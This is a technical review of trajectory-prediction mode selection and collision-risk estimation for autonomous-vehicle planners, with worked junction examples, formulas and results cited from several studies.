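| EMP, Waymo | 9.26 m, 66.5% | 6.66 m, 63.1% | 3.86 m, 65.8% | 3.46 m, 57.7% |

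Greedy selection had the largest average error in every row. For Wayformer on nuScenes, merging the same 64 paths instead cut the error by almost two thirds, so the large error came from the selection, not from a lack of good paths. The published versions of Wayformer and MTR already avoid greedy selection. Wayformer merges its paths, and MTR uses suppression.

Suppression helps less because it removes only close duplicates. In the example with 64 modes, the 54 straight paths have endpoints spread over 12 metres. With a limit of 1.2 metres, at least five of them remain, all with higher weights than any turning path, so the turn is still missing from the final five. With a limit of 4 metres, at most four remain, and a turning path takes the next place. That path still has the weight of one fragment, 0.005, unless the planner adds the weights of the paths that suppression removed.

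Merging can recover the turn's full probability. If the ten turning paths form one cluster and the planner adds their weights, the cluster has a probability of 0.05 and plan A's risk is again 0.0202. But if a cluster combines different manoeuvres, its average path may match none of them. Suppose the ten turning paths share a cluster with six slow paths that go straight. The turning paths end 11.2 metres to the side after three seconds and have about a third of the cluster's weight, so the merged path ends 3.6 metres to the side, where no car goes.

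The miss rates on the Waymo data are consistent with this kind of averaging. Merging more than halved Wayformer's average error there but raised its miss rate from 69.5% to 75.7%. It apparently made large errors much rarer but also left fewer paths close to the truth. For a planner that checks whether a neighbour will enter the ego lane, an error of a few metres can matter as much as a far larger one.

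Training for five paths gave the lowest miss rate in every row and the lowest average error in all but one. However, it fixes the number of paths. Wu and colleagues recommend it when the planner always needs the same number, and merging when the number may change and computing time allows. They measured only displacement and likelihood, and did not use a planner or test for collisions.

### Repairing the weights

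For cases where merging is too slow, Wu and colleagues propose changing only the weights. Their repair is one step of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting Gaussian mixtures. Instead of giving all the credit for a recorded path y to the closest mode, it gives mode k the share

r_k = w_k·N(y | μ_k, Σ_k) / [w₁·N(y | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w₆₄·N(y | μ₆₄, Σ₆₄)].

The shares sum to one. A small additional network then learns to predict them from the scene, while the 64 paths stay the same.

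Suppose a recorded turn ends 0.9 metres from one predicted path and 1.0 metre from another. The paths have equal weights, and each has a cloud with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Winner-take-all training gives the first path a share of 1 and the second 0. The repair gives them 0.52 and 0.48, so moving the recording by a few centimetres changes the shares only slightly. Paths in the middle of a dense group receive shares from many recordings, so they move up the ranking.

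On nuScenes, the repair reduced Wayformer's final error from 8.29 to 5.70 metres with greedy selection, and from 7.02 to 5.09 metres with suppression. MTR's error with suppression fell from 4.44 to 3.75 metres. These errors are still well above the 3.05 and 2.85 metres achieved with merging. The negative log-likelihood of the five selected modes fell from about 4,400 to 1,800 for Wayformer and from 519 to 354 for MTR. Such high values suggest that the true path often lies far outside all five clouds, which new weights cannot correct.

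On the Waymo data, the repair lowered the average error by only 5% to 10%, and the miss rate rose in three of the four comparisons. Wayformer's miss rate rose from 69.5% to 75.7% with greedy selection and from 68.4% to 75.3% with suppression. MTR's fell from 63.4% to 62.5% with greedy selection and rose from 59.1% to 60.3% with suppression.

The repair also does little to keep a rare manoeuvre in the selection. It divides credit among modes whose clouds overlap, so the ten turning modes in the example would still total about 0.05. Greedy selection could still fill all five places with paths that go straight.

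*Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) assigns similar soft shares before the predictor is trained. It clusters the recorded paths with K-means, fits a Gaussian to each cluster and calculates the probability that each path belongs to each cluster. These probabilities then guide trajectory generation.

Kim and Kong note that Trajectron++ is a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network with a hidden variable. Instead of using winner-take-all training, it spreads each training example over its 25 behaviours, much as r_k spreads it over modes. Extra behaviours along one lane therefore bring less benefit than extra paths do in K-means. The weights can still be wrong for other reasons, such as too many turns in the recordings or a wrong class from the detector. Even with correct weights, greedy selection would still drop a rare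 turn, because a weight of 0.05 is small.

### What displacement error rewards

A predictor's designers usually choose the mode-selection method that gives the lowest minADE or minFDE. Both scores weight each outcome by how often it occurs in the test data, regardless of its consequences for the ego vehicle.

The junction example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a predictor offers five paths and, as before, the cars that go straight end up evenly spread over 12 metres. Five evenly spaced straight paths give these cars an average error of 0.6 metres, and four give 0.75 metres. A turning car ends about 11.3 metres from the nearest straight path, or, say, 0.5 metres from a path that covers the turn. If the turn has a probability of 0.05, using one of the five paths to cover it lowers the average error over all cars from 1.13 to 0.74 metres. But if the turn has a probability of 0.01, five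 straight paths have the lower average error, 0.71 metres compared with 0.75. The two options have equal average errors when the probability of a turn is about 0.014.

Without that turn, however, plan A's estimated risk is 0.0002 instead of 0.0042. The forecast with the better score is 15 centimetres more accurate for cars that go straight, but it understates the risk by a factor of 21.

Displacement error also treats a turn across the ego lane the same as an equally likely turn away from it. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* argues more generally that forecasts with equal scores can lead to very different planning results. *TIP* (2021) therefore trains a predictor to be useful for the driving task as well as accurate.

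Experiments support these concerns. *MMCM* (2025) studied human body motion and found that two common displacement scores barely changed as rare modes were removed step by step from a complete set of futures. *P4P* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether leading predictors of vehicle motion identified conflicts with the ego vehicle. Their success rate was low, and a large percentage of the simulated drives ended in collisions.

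Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran three predictors with the same planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. In scenarios where predictions were more accurate (lower minADE), the ego vehicle tended to drive slightly worse, with correlations between accuracy and driving score of −0.34 to −0.39. Accuracy had almost no correlation with collisions. Each correlation compares different scenes for one predictor, so it may partly reflect the type of scene. Slow traffic, for example, is easy to predict but also limits the ego vehicle's progress. A wider spread of predicted paths was correlated with worse driving for MTR and Wayformer (−0.59 for both) but with better driving for AutoBots (0.61).

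### Choosing modes by their effect on the ego vehicle

Another approach keeps the futures that would require different responses from the ego vehicle. *LookOut* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to produce a small set of futures, each containing one path for every road user in the scene. Training rewards the set when at least one future is close to what happened. It also runs the planner on each future and rewards differences between the resulting ego plans. At the junction, two futures in which the oncoming car goes straight at slightly different speeds lead to the same ego plan, so the reward for difference is almost zero. Replacing one of them with a future in which the car turns increases that reward, because the ego vehicle would have to brake.

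This reward could encourage unrealistic futures, such as cars that appear directly in front of the ego vehicle. To prevent that, Cui, Casas and colleagues first trained the path-generating part of the network on ordinary recordings and then froze it. Another network assigns each future a probability. It is trained on soft targets that give more probability to the futures closest to what happened. The planner therefore receives the dangerous future with an estimate of how likely it is.

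In closed-loop simulations of challenging scenes, LookOut collided in 7.93% of runs, and in 10.98% when training left out the reward for different ego plans. These rates match 13 and 18 collisions in 164 runs, so the difference may be only five collisions. The version without the reward also travelled about 10% farther. When all futures were given equal probability, the collision rate was 9.15% and the ego vehicle made slightly less progress, which suggests that the planner braked for unlikely dangers.

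In the same study, spreading the paths apart without regard to the ego vehicle raised the collision rate. One baseline predictor had a rate of 8.54%, while two methods that make such a predictor's samples more varied had rates of 14.63% and 17.07%. The baselines used a planner that commits to a single plan for all futures. With that planner, LookOut's own futures led to a collision rate of 12.80%, so the full LookOut system's lower rate depended on keeping a separate response for each future. Risk-biased sampling, which draws dangerous futures more often than their probability warrants, serves a similar purpose to LookOut's sampling.

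Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues apply the idea after prediction, so their method works with an ordinary predictor such as MTR. For each predicted mode, it calculates the ego vehicle's driving corridor, the positions the vehicle can reach at each moment without hitting the neighbour. To compare two modes, it divides the area their corridors share by the total area they cover at each time step, then multiplies these ratios. If the product exceeds a threshold, the method merges the modes, adds their probabilities and keeps only the shared part of the corridors. A plan inside the merged corridor therefore avoids the predicted paths of both modes.

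In the example with 64 modes, the 54 straight paths leave the ego lane free and would merge into one corridor with a probability of 0.95. The ten turning paths block the lane at about the same time and would merge into another with a probability of 0.05, so two corridors could replace the 64 modes without losing the turn. A low merging threshold combines corridors that differ substantially, which leaves the ego vehicle little room and makes it cautious. Raising the threshold leaves more corridors to compute. If more corridors remain than the planner can handle, the method keeps those with the highest total probability, so a rare turn can again be lost.

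In 100 simulated merges, a planner that used only the most likely prediction collided in 6 runs. A planner that used the four most likely predictions collided once, and one that used two merged corridors never collided. The corridor planner took 64 ms on average, compared with 233 ms for the four-prediction planner, and completed 96 merges, compared with 92. A difference of one collision in 100 runs is too small to rank these two planners for safety, but the corridor planner was clearly faster.

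*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested the corridor planner on 50 interactive nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. With Wayformer's forecasts, a planner that used only the most likely mode collided in 14% of scenes and the corridor planner in 6%. When both planners received the neighbours' true future paths, the rates were 12% and 2%. That gap must have come from something other than which modes the planners kept, since each had only one future to plan for. The 8-point gap with Wayformer is therefore not good evidence that the extra modes prevented collisions.

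## Turning a forecast into a collision probability

The planner has a few modes for each neighbour, each with a weight and a Gaussian distribution over positions at every time step. To get the collision risk of a candidate plan, it calculates the probability of a collision with one neighbour, in one mode, at one instant, then combines these probabilities over modes, time steps and neighbours. Good methods exist for calculating the probability at a single instant, but combining the time steps can cause much larger errors, because collisions predicted a tenth of a second apart are usually the same event.

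### One neighbour at one instant

Two vehicles collide when their outlines overlap. For given headings, this happens exactly when the neighbour's centre is inside the combined region, or Minkowski sum. The edge of this region is the path the neighbour's centre would trace if the neighbour slid around the ego vehicle, just touching it and keeping the same heading. For two cars 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, the region is a 10 by 4 metre rectangle if they are parallel and a 7 by 7 metre square if they are at right angles. At other angles it has eight sides.

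The collision probability is the share of the neighbour's cloud that falls inside the combined region. For Gaussian positions, Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, write it as

P = ∫_S N(x | μ, Σ_ego + Σ_nb) dx.

S is the combined region, μ is the neighbour's average position relative to the ego vehicle, and Σ_ego and Σ_nb are the covariances of the two positions. The covariances add because an error in either position changes their relative position. Planners often treat the ego vehicle's planned position as exact, which leaves only the neighbour's covariance.

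In the junction example, suppose the oncoming car has turned through 90 degrees. Its predicted centre is 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's centre and 1 metre to the side, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction. The vehicles overlap if the oncoming car's centre is within 3.5 metres of the ego centre both lengthways and sideways. The probabilities are 0.227 lengthways and 0.882 sideways, so the collision probability at this instant is 0.227 × 0.882 = 0.20.

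That figure applies only if the car turns. For K modes, the probability at one instant is

P = w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ + … + w_K·P_K,

where w_k is the mode probability and P_k the collision probability within mode k. The turn contributes 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the modes for going straight add almost nothing.

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) warns that a weighted sum can underestimate risk when an unlikely mode has a high collision probability. The sum is the correct collision probability if the weights are correct, but a total of 0.01 could come entirely from a 5% chance of a turn with a 20% collision probability, or from a 1% chance of collision whatever the driver does. A planner that keeps the separate values P_k can distinguish these cases and check how much its estimate depends on one small weight.

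### Rectangles, circles and points

When the neighbour's heading is uncertain, the integral must cover heading as well as the two position variables, because the combined region changes as the neighbour rotates. Replacing each vehicle with a circle removes the heading variable, but a circle around a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide has a radius of 2.69 metres and extends 1.69 metres beyond each side.

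The table shows the effect in the crossing case above and in a passing case, where two cars travelling in opposite directions are exactly side by side. Their centres are 3.5 metres apart, and only the sideways position is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

| Shape of each vehicle | Crossing | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 0.20 | 0.0013 |
| One circle | 0.48 | 0.9999 |
| Three circles in a row | 0.31 | 0.036 |

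With one circle per vehicle, a planner would expect a crash with almost every oncoming car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, instead cover each vehicle with a row of N overlapping circles of radius

r = √((l/2N)² + (w/2)²),

where l and w are the vehicle's length and width. Three circles on the 5-metre car have a radius of 1.30 metres and extend only 0.30 metres beyond its sides. For each possible position of the neighbour, the method finds the headings at which any two circles touch. It merges overlapping ranges of headings so that no collision counts twice, and then integrates over heading and position. The estimate can never be too low, because the circles cover both rectangles completely.

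In three simulated encounters, the estimates with two and three circles differed by up to about ten percentage points, and using more than three circles did not noticeably improve the estimate. However, an error that is small in percentage points can be large relative to the true probability. In the passing case above, going from three circles to four lowers the estimate from 0.036 to 0.011, compared with 0.0013 for the rectangles. With four circles, a planner with a 1% limit on collision probability would still refuse this safe pass. The method also assumes that errors in position and heading are independent, but a car that turns more sharply than predicted ends up both farther to the side and rotated further.

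*MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) represents each vehicle by one small circle, which slides along the vehicle's centreline to the point nearest the other vehicle. The calculation took 45 microseconds on average, compared with 601 for several fixed circles, 38 for one large circle and 13,500 for 10,000 random samples. The small circles leave part of each vehicle uncovered, so the estimated collision probability can be too low. With a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in the heading, the bound on this shortfall reached 49.6% in the paper's tests. The estimate can also be too high. In a close pass with almost no uncertainty in the heading, it was 0.325, compared with 0.023 from sampled rectangles.

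Kern and Birkner limit the shortfall to 0.3% by adding a safety distance of R/cos(3σ) − R, where R is the sum of the two radii and σ is the standard deviation of the heading. For their cars, R is 3.11 metres. The extra distance is 15 centimetres when σ is 0.1 radians, but 41 metres when σ is 0.5 radians, the value used in their main tests. The method is therefore practical only when the heading uncertainty is small. Kern and Birkner note that ellipses are also less conservative than a single circle, but the method they cite for ellipses ignores heading uncertainty.

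Another option is to keep the ego vehicle's rectangle and reduce the other vehicle to points. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, use its four corners and centre. For each point, they use cubature, a weighted sum of the cloud's density at 12 × 12 chosen positions, to calculate the probability that the point lies inside the ego rectangle. They then multiply the five probabilities of staying outside, as if the points moved independently.

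Weiss and Behl designed the five-point rule for overtaking in racing, where the cars are nearly parallel and any overlap puts a corner of one inside the other. At a junction, the front of the ego vehicle can hit the middle of the other car's side while all five points remain outside the ego rectangle. In the crossing case, the rule gives a collision probability of 0.13 instead of 0.20.

A faster approximation multiplies the density at the centre of the combined region by the region's area. Paiola and colleagues point out that the result may be lower than the true probability. With one circle per car in the crossing case, the approximation gives 0.14, while the exact integral over the same circles is 0.48. Using the highest density anywhere in the region instead guarantees an overestimate.

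Shah and colleagues avoid the integral by drawing an ellipse that contains the neighbour's centre with a chosen probability and enlarging it by the vehicle's rectangle. With a 99% ellipse, a plan that stays outside the enlarged region has a collision probability of at most 1% at that instant. The probability is in fact at most 0.12%, because the ellipse extends 3.03 standard deviations from its centre and the collision region lies entirely on one side of it. The rule is safe, but it can exclude plans that a 1% limit would allow.

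### Holding the mode fixed over time

A collision anywhere along the plan counts, so the planner must combine the instants into one probability for the whole horizon. The order of the calculation matters. The planner should first find the collision probability over the horizon within each mode, and only then weight the modes:

P(plan) = w₁·P(collision at any time | mode 1) + … + w_K·P(collision at any time | mode K).

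Suppose the oncoming car has a 5% probability of turning, and if it turns, the collision probability is 0.2 at each of 30 time steps. If we assume for simplicity that the steps within the mode are independent, the probability of at least one collision if the car turns is 1 − 0.8³⁰ = 0.999. The total risk is 0.05 × 0.999, or about 0.05.

If the planner weights the modes at each step first, every step has a collision probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Combining the 30 steps gives 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26, about five times the correct value. This calculation redraws the driver's decision at every step, so the probability that the car turns at least once becomes 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79 instead of the forecast 0.05. The error is largest when the ego vehicle stays in danger for many steps. If the collision probability within the mode is small over the whole horizon, weighting the modes before or after combining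 the steps gives nearly the same result.

### Adding up the time steps

Within a single mode, the planner still has to combine the collision probabilities from different time steps. Suppose that under plan A, in which the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the turning car could hit it at four steps half a second apart, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. The table compares three common rules for combining these probabilities. In the last column, the planner checks twice as often, so each probability appears twice.

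| Rule | Steps of 0.5 s | Steps of 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single step | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Independent steps | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Sum of the steps | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The highest collision probability at any single step is a lower limit on the probability for the whole path, since some of the paths that miss at that step collide at another. The independence rule, one minus the product of the probabilities of no collision at each step, assumes that avoiding a crash at one step doesn't change the probability of a crash at the next. Paiola and colleagues show that its result approaches 1 as the steps get finer, so any path with some risk would appear certain to end in a crash. The sum of the per-step probabilities, known as the union bound, is an upper limit whether or not the steps are independent, but it also grows as the steps get finer.

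Longer time steps can instead miss collisions. Two cars approaching each other at a combined 20 m/s close 10 metres in half a second, so they could meet and pass between two checks. The sum of the per-step probabilities is an upper limit only on the probability of a collision at the moments checked.

The right rule depends on how quickly the uncertainty changes. Paiola and colleagues compare falling debris, where each moment brings a new and nearly independent danger, with a pillar whose position is fixed but unknown. For the pillar, they merge the combined regions from all steps into one swept area and integrate the cloud over it once, so no collision is counted twice. A driver's decision to turn is like the pillar's position, since it is already made but unknown to the planner. Uncertainty about the driver's speed and path falls between the two cases, and the planner cannot tell how strongly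 errors at different steps are linked from a forecast that gives only a separate cloud for each step. The 0.4 used for plan A so far is within the range of 0.20 to 0.50 in the half-second column.

Two other approaches avoid combining separate clouds. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) pairs whole possible paths of the two vehicles, multiplies their probabilities, and scales down the probability of each later collision by the probability that no earlier one has happened. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a model to estimate the collision probability over the whole horizon directly.

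### Collision rates

A survival model, the kind that statisticians use for lifetimes, replaces the probability at each step with a rate per second. If the rate at time t is λ(t), the probability of a collision by time T is

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

Halving the step length only makes the integral more accurate, provided that λ is a true rate.

Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, derive a collision rate by counting how often the neighbour crosses the ego vehicle's boundary from outside. A neighbour approaching the front bumper at speed v will cross it within a short time dt if the distance between them is less than v·dt. The rate for the front bumper is therefore the probability density of the neighbour's position there, multiplied by the approach speed and averaged over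 the possible speeds. If the density, summed across the bumper's width, is 0.02 per metre and the approach speed is 10 m/s, the rate is 0.2 per second. The total rate is the sum of the rates for all four sides.

Integrating this rate over time gives the expected number of entries, which is an upper bound on the probability of at least one entry. The two differ only if some paths enter more than once. In 10 million simulated paths over eight seconds, 45% entered the ego vehicle's outline, and 99.8% of those entered only once, so the bound was almost exact. This method also gives the time of first contact, whereas the probability of overlap can peak after the collision, too late to help with avoidance. It needs the distribution of the neighbour's velocity as well as its position. Trajectron++ can supply this because its equations of motion include speed and heading, but a predictor that outputs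 only positions cannot.

Weiss and Behl need only the overlap probability P(t) at each instant, which they convert into a rate with λ = P/(1 − P). On 446 simulated racing overtakes, they compared the resulting collision probability with the share of 2,000 sampled paths that collided. The average error was 0.065, compared with 0.450 when time steps were treated as independent and 0.477 when the highest overlap between two circles was used. Replacing the five-point overlap calculation with dense sampling reduced the error only to 0.058, so most of the remaining error came from combining the instants into one probability.

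However, λ = P/(1 − P) has no units, so using it as a rate makes the result depend on the unit of time. If P is 0.2 for three seconds, λ is 0.25, and the risk is 1 − exp(−0.75) = 0.53 with time in seconds but 0.999 with time in tenths of a second. Altendorfer and Wilkmann make the same objection to integrating overlap probabilities in general, because the integral has the dimension of time. The formula worked well for six-second racing manoeuvres measured in seconds, but it may not work as well at a junction, where the danger might last half a second.

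### Weighting by severity

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected crash severity. Inside the integral, the method multiplies the probability of each configuration by the severity of a crash in that configuration. The row of circles makes this convenient, because a touching pair of circles identifies which parts of the vehicles meet. Each pair has its own severity function, and when several pairs touch at once, the method averages them. With three circles per vehicle, including severity added only about 8 microseconds to a 422-microsecond calculation.

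Their example bases severity on kinetic energy and a weight for the point of impact. In simulated side impacts, the highest risk values were 121,000 for a hit on the ego vehicle's middle, 107,000 for its front and 69,000 for its rear. The speed terms are doubtful because the energy available to crush two cars depends on the square of their relative speed. For cars at 15 and 5 m/s, the square is 20² = 400 head-on and 10² = 100 from behind. The example uses 15² + 5² = 250 and 15² − 5² = 200, so it greatly understates how much worse the head-on crash is. Its highest risk values for these two cases were close, at 330,000 and 310,000.

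Accounting for severity can change the relative risk of plans as well as the risk of each one. Easing off at the junction reduces the collision probability by a factor of 17. If it also halves the impact speed, the impact energy falls by a factor of four and the expected severity by a factor of about 68.

*MC-Risk* (Link, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a map of risk around the ego vehicle. Each path predicted for a neighbour adds a band of risk along its length, scaled by the mode probability and by a severity term that depends on mass and speed. In simulated scenes that ended in collisions, the map identified the dangerous road users with an F1 score of 68.6%, compared with 65.7% for a simple distance rule and 51.8% for checking a learned predictor's paths for overlap. The F1 score penalises both misses and false alarms. The map's values are not probabilities, so a planner can use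 them in its cost function but cannot compare them with a limit such as 1%.

### Several neighbours

If the neighbours behave independently, the total risk is one minus the product of the probabilities of avoiding each one. Blake, Bordallo and colleagues (2018), in *FPR*, use the sum of the separate risks instead, which is never too low and is accurate when the risks are small. Five neighbours with a risk of 0.01 each give 0.049 by the product rule and 0.05 by the sum. With a risk of 0.2 each, they give 0.67 and 1.0. Summing also saves time, because the planner can add the neighbours' position distributions once and reuse the total for every candidate plan.

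Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, also add the neighbours' position densities and treat the total as a collision rate, assuming that the neighbours do not interact. A position density is not a rate per second either, so this total also depends on the unit of time. They note that an acceptable limit may have to come from empirical data.

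Neighbours interact, but Trajectron++ and similar predictors produce marginal forecasts, which give the probabilities for each neighbour separately. A joint forecast gives probabilities for combinations of their trajectories. Suppose the ego vehicle is planning to enter a gap that is free only if cars X and Y both wait, and each has a 0.5 probability of going.

| How X and Y are linked | True risk | Product rule | Sum |
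|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them goes | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Both go or both wait | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The marginal forecasts are identical in both rows, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two situations. The product rule underestimates the collision probability in one row and overestimates it in the other. The sum never underestimates it, however the cars' movements are related, but it can make a planner overly cautious.

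For a fixed plan, the sum is often good enough. With five neighbours and six modes each, calculating the plan's total risk under independence takes only 5 × 6 = 30 calculations, one for each mode of each neighbour. A planner that prepares a different response for each future also needs to know which combinations of modes can occur, and their number grows quickly. The same five neighbours have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, or about 9.8 million with all 25 modes of Trajectron++. Checking 15 candidate plans against the 7,776 combinations takes 116,640 comparisons per time step.

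One shortcut uses one mode number for the whole scene, so if one neighbour follows its mode 2, they all do. This leaves six scenes instead of 7,776. It makes sense if training scored all the neighbours' paths together. With marginal forecasts, the numbering is arbitrary, and the shortcut gives zero probability to every other combination. Suppose two cars each have a 0.05 probability of turning across the ego lane and a 0.4 chance of hitting the ego vehicle if they do. Turning has the same mode number for both. The shortcut then gives the planner no scene in which only one of them turns, and the risk is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.032. If the cars decide independently, the risk is 0.0396.

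Joint predictors such as ScePT give more plausible combinations of trajectories, but a short list of scenes can omit a rare turn, just as a short list of modes can. Suppose five cars each have a 0.05 probability of turning, independently of one another, and two equally likely speeds. There are 32 scenes in which nobody turns, each with probability 0.024. Each scene with exactly one turn has probability 0.0013, so none of the six most probable scenes contains a turn. A planner can avoid this omission by judging each plan by its marginal risks summed over all modes, and using the joint scenes only to work out how the ego vehicle should respond.

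## How many samples a risk estimate needs

A planner can estimate a plan's collision risk by Monte Carlo sampling. It draws a set of complete futures from the predictor, checks the plan against each one, and takes the share that contain a collision as the risk. This avoids much of the difficulty of combining risks across time steps and neighbours. A sampled car that overlaps the ego vehicle at four successive checks counts as one collision. If the predictor samples all the neighbours together, the estimate also reflects how their decisions depend on one another. The method works with any predictor that can produce samples, but collisions are rare, so a small set of futures often contains none.

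### The error of a count

Let p be the true collision risk under the forecast. If a draw scores 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that, divided by p, is the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)).

When the collision probability p is small, the relative standard error of an estimate from n samples is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of collisions among them. A 10% error therefore requires about 100 sampled collisions, however rare collisions are, so safer plans need more samples. At the junction, plan A (keep speed) has a risk of 0.0202 and needs about 4,900 samples, while plan B (ease off) has a risk of 0.0012 and needs about 84,000.

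Planners often have far fewer draws than that, and the turn has a probability of only 0.05.

| Draws | Chance that no draw shows the turn | Chance that no draw hits plan A | Relative error for plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 88% | 284% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 156% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 70% |

### Why few samples make a planner optimistic

These estimates would be correct on average, but a planner acts on one at a time. With 20 draws, plan A's estimated risk can only be a multiple of 5%, and it is 0 in 67% of planning cycles. A planner that accepts any plan with an estimated risk below 1% would accept plan A in those cycles, although its true risk is twice the limit.

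Choosing among many candidates makes this worse. Suppose 15 candidate plans each have a true risk of 0.02, and the planner draws 100 separate futures for each. Each plan has a 13% chance of showing no collisions, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 15 shows none. The planner then picks a plan with no sampled collisions and treats its risk as zero.

Testing every candidate plan on the same sampled futures keeps differences between samples from affecting the comparison. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a planner that does this with only eight futures per plan. At the junction, a turn that causes a collision under plan B would usually cause one under plan A as well, so plan A would rarely look safer. But 36% of sets of 20 futures still contain no turn, in which case both plans look safe and the planner has no reason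 to slow down.

*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) measured this optimism in a simulation. A car approaches a pedestrian who crosses the road either slowly or quickly, with equal probability, and only the slow walker is in danger. The planner tried to maintain the car's speed while limiting the tail average, the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes. With fewer than 16 samples, it chose plans with significantly higher true risk, because it underestimated the risk and put too much weight on maintaining speed.

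Random estimates also make a planner erratic, because a plan near the limit on collision probability can pass with one set of draws and fail with the next. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated an overtaking manoeuvre eight times with identical settings, estimating the collision probability from 1,000 draws at each step of the optimisation. The car took a different path each time, with rapid changes in speed and heading, and in four runs the optimiser became unable to find a plan that met the limit. With 10,000 draws the fluctuations were manageable, but each estimate took about 23 times as long as their formula based on rows of circles.

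Planners don't have time to simply draw more samples. Wang and colleagues needed 107 ms on a desktop processor to evaluate one plan against one neighbour with 10,000 samples. At that speed, evaluating 15 plans against five neighbours would take 8 seconds, and many planners have to produce a new plan every 100 ms.

### Calculating the risk without sampling

If the forecast is a Gaussian mixture, the planner can calculate the collision probability instead of estimating it from samples. Wang and colleagues tested this with a small network trained on part of Argoverse. Each forecast had three modes and 30 time steps, so each plan required 90 probabilities. Each is the probability that the neighbour's position x satisfies xᵀQx ≤ 1, where the matrix Q describes an ellipse around the ego vehicle.

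This probability has no exact formula, but fast numerical methods can approximate it. Imhof's method evaluates an integral to any chosen precision. The Liu–Tang–Zhang method replaces the distribution of xᵀQx with a standard one that matches its asymmetry and the weight of its tails as closely as possible.

| Method | Time per forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Imhof | 91 ms | Used as the reference |
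| Liu–Tang–Zhang | 27 ms | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 draws | 107 ms | 0.38 |
| 50,000 draws | 423 ms | 0.13 |
| 100,000 draws | 1,329 ms | 0.12 |

The times are averages over 500 scenarios. For the errors, Wang and colleagues took the largest error at any time step in each scenario and averaged it over only 170 scenarios. They left out the rest, apparently because the risk there was too small to distinguish from the reference method's own tolerance. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws cut the error by a factor of 3.2, about √10, as the formula predicts.

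The error of 0.0002 applies to the probability at a single instant. To cover the whole horizon, Wang and colleagues use the independence rule within each mode, which tends to overstate the risk. Counting whole sampled paths avoids this problem if the predictor links the steps of each path realistically.

Even the faster method would take 2 seconds to check 15 plans against five neighbours one at a time, so it needs faster code or parallel hardware. Blake and colleagues add up the neighbours once for all plans, so the computation grows with the number of plans plus the number of neighbours (20 here) instead of their product (75). They recommend using the resulting upper bound on risk to discard plans above a limit, but not to find the best plan.

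Some forecasts are not Gaussian, such as the arc-shaped clouds that a very uncertain turning rate produces. For these, Wang and colleagues bound the risk using only the distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance. Let g be a quantity that is positive when the neighbour is outside the ellipse and negative inside. If its average E[g] is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(g ≤ 0) ≤ Var(g) / (Var(g) + E[g]²).

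The bound holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, so it is usually loose. If the mean of g is four standard deviations above zero, the bound is 1/17, or 0.059, while the probability that a Gaussian g falls below zero is 0.00003. To bring the bound below 1%, the mean must be almost ten standard deviations above zero, compared with 2.3 for a Gaussian.

In 50 simulated scenarios, this method took 80 ms per plan on average, compared with 140 seconds for a million draws. Its bound was too high by an average of 0.012 at the worst time step. That is ten times the total risk of plan B, so a planner with a 1% risk limit could reject plan B only because the bound is loose.

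Sum-of-squares programming gives tighter bounds by searching for a polynomial that is at least 1 wherever g ≤ 0 and never negative elsewhere. The polynomial's average value is an upper bound on the collision probability, and the planner can compute that average from the moments of g. Second-order polynomials gave nearly the same bound as Chebyshev's inequality, and higher orders gave much tighter ones, especially for small risks. But each time step took 42 to 49 ms to solve, or more than a second for a 30-step plan, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the method was still too slow to use while driving.

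### Drawing dangerous futures more often

Importance sampling keeps the random draws but takes them from a different distribution, the proposal, in which collisions are more common. If P is the forecast and Q the proposal, the estimate from n draws x₁ to x_n is

(1/n) · Σ f(x_i) · P(x_i)/Q(x_i),

where f is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the weight of the draw. It corrects for how much more or less often the proposal produces that future than the forecast does.

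At the junction, suppose the proposal makes the car turn half the time instead of 5% of the time. Each turn then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each straight path a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A 10% error for plan A now takes about 480 draws instead of 4,900. For plan B, the number falls only from 84,000 to about 32,000, because collisions with a car that goes straight make up 16% of the risk and this proposal does not make them more common among the straight paths.

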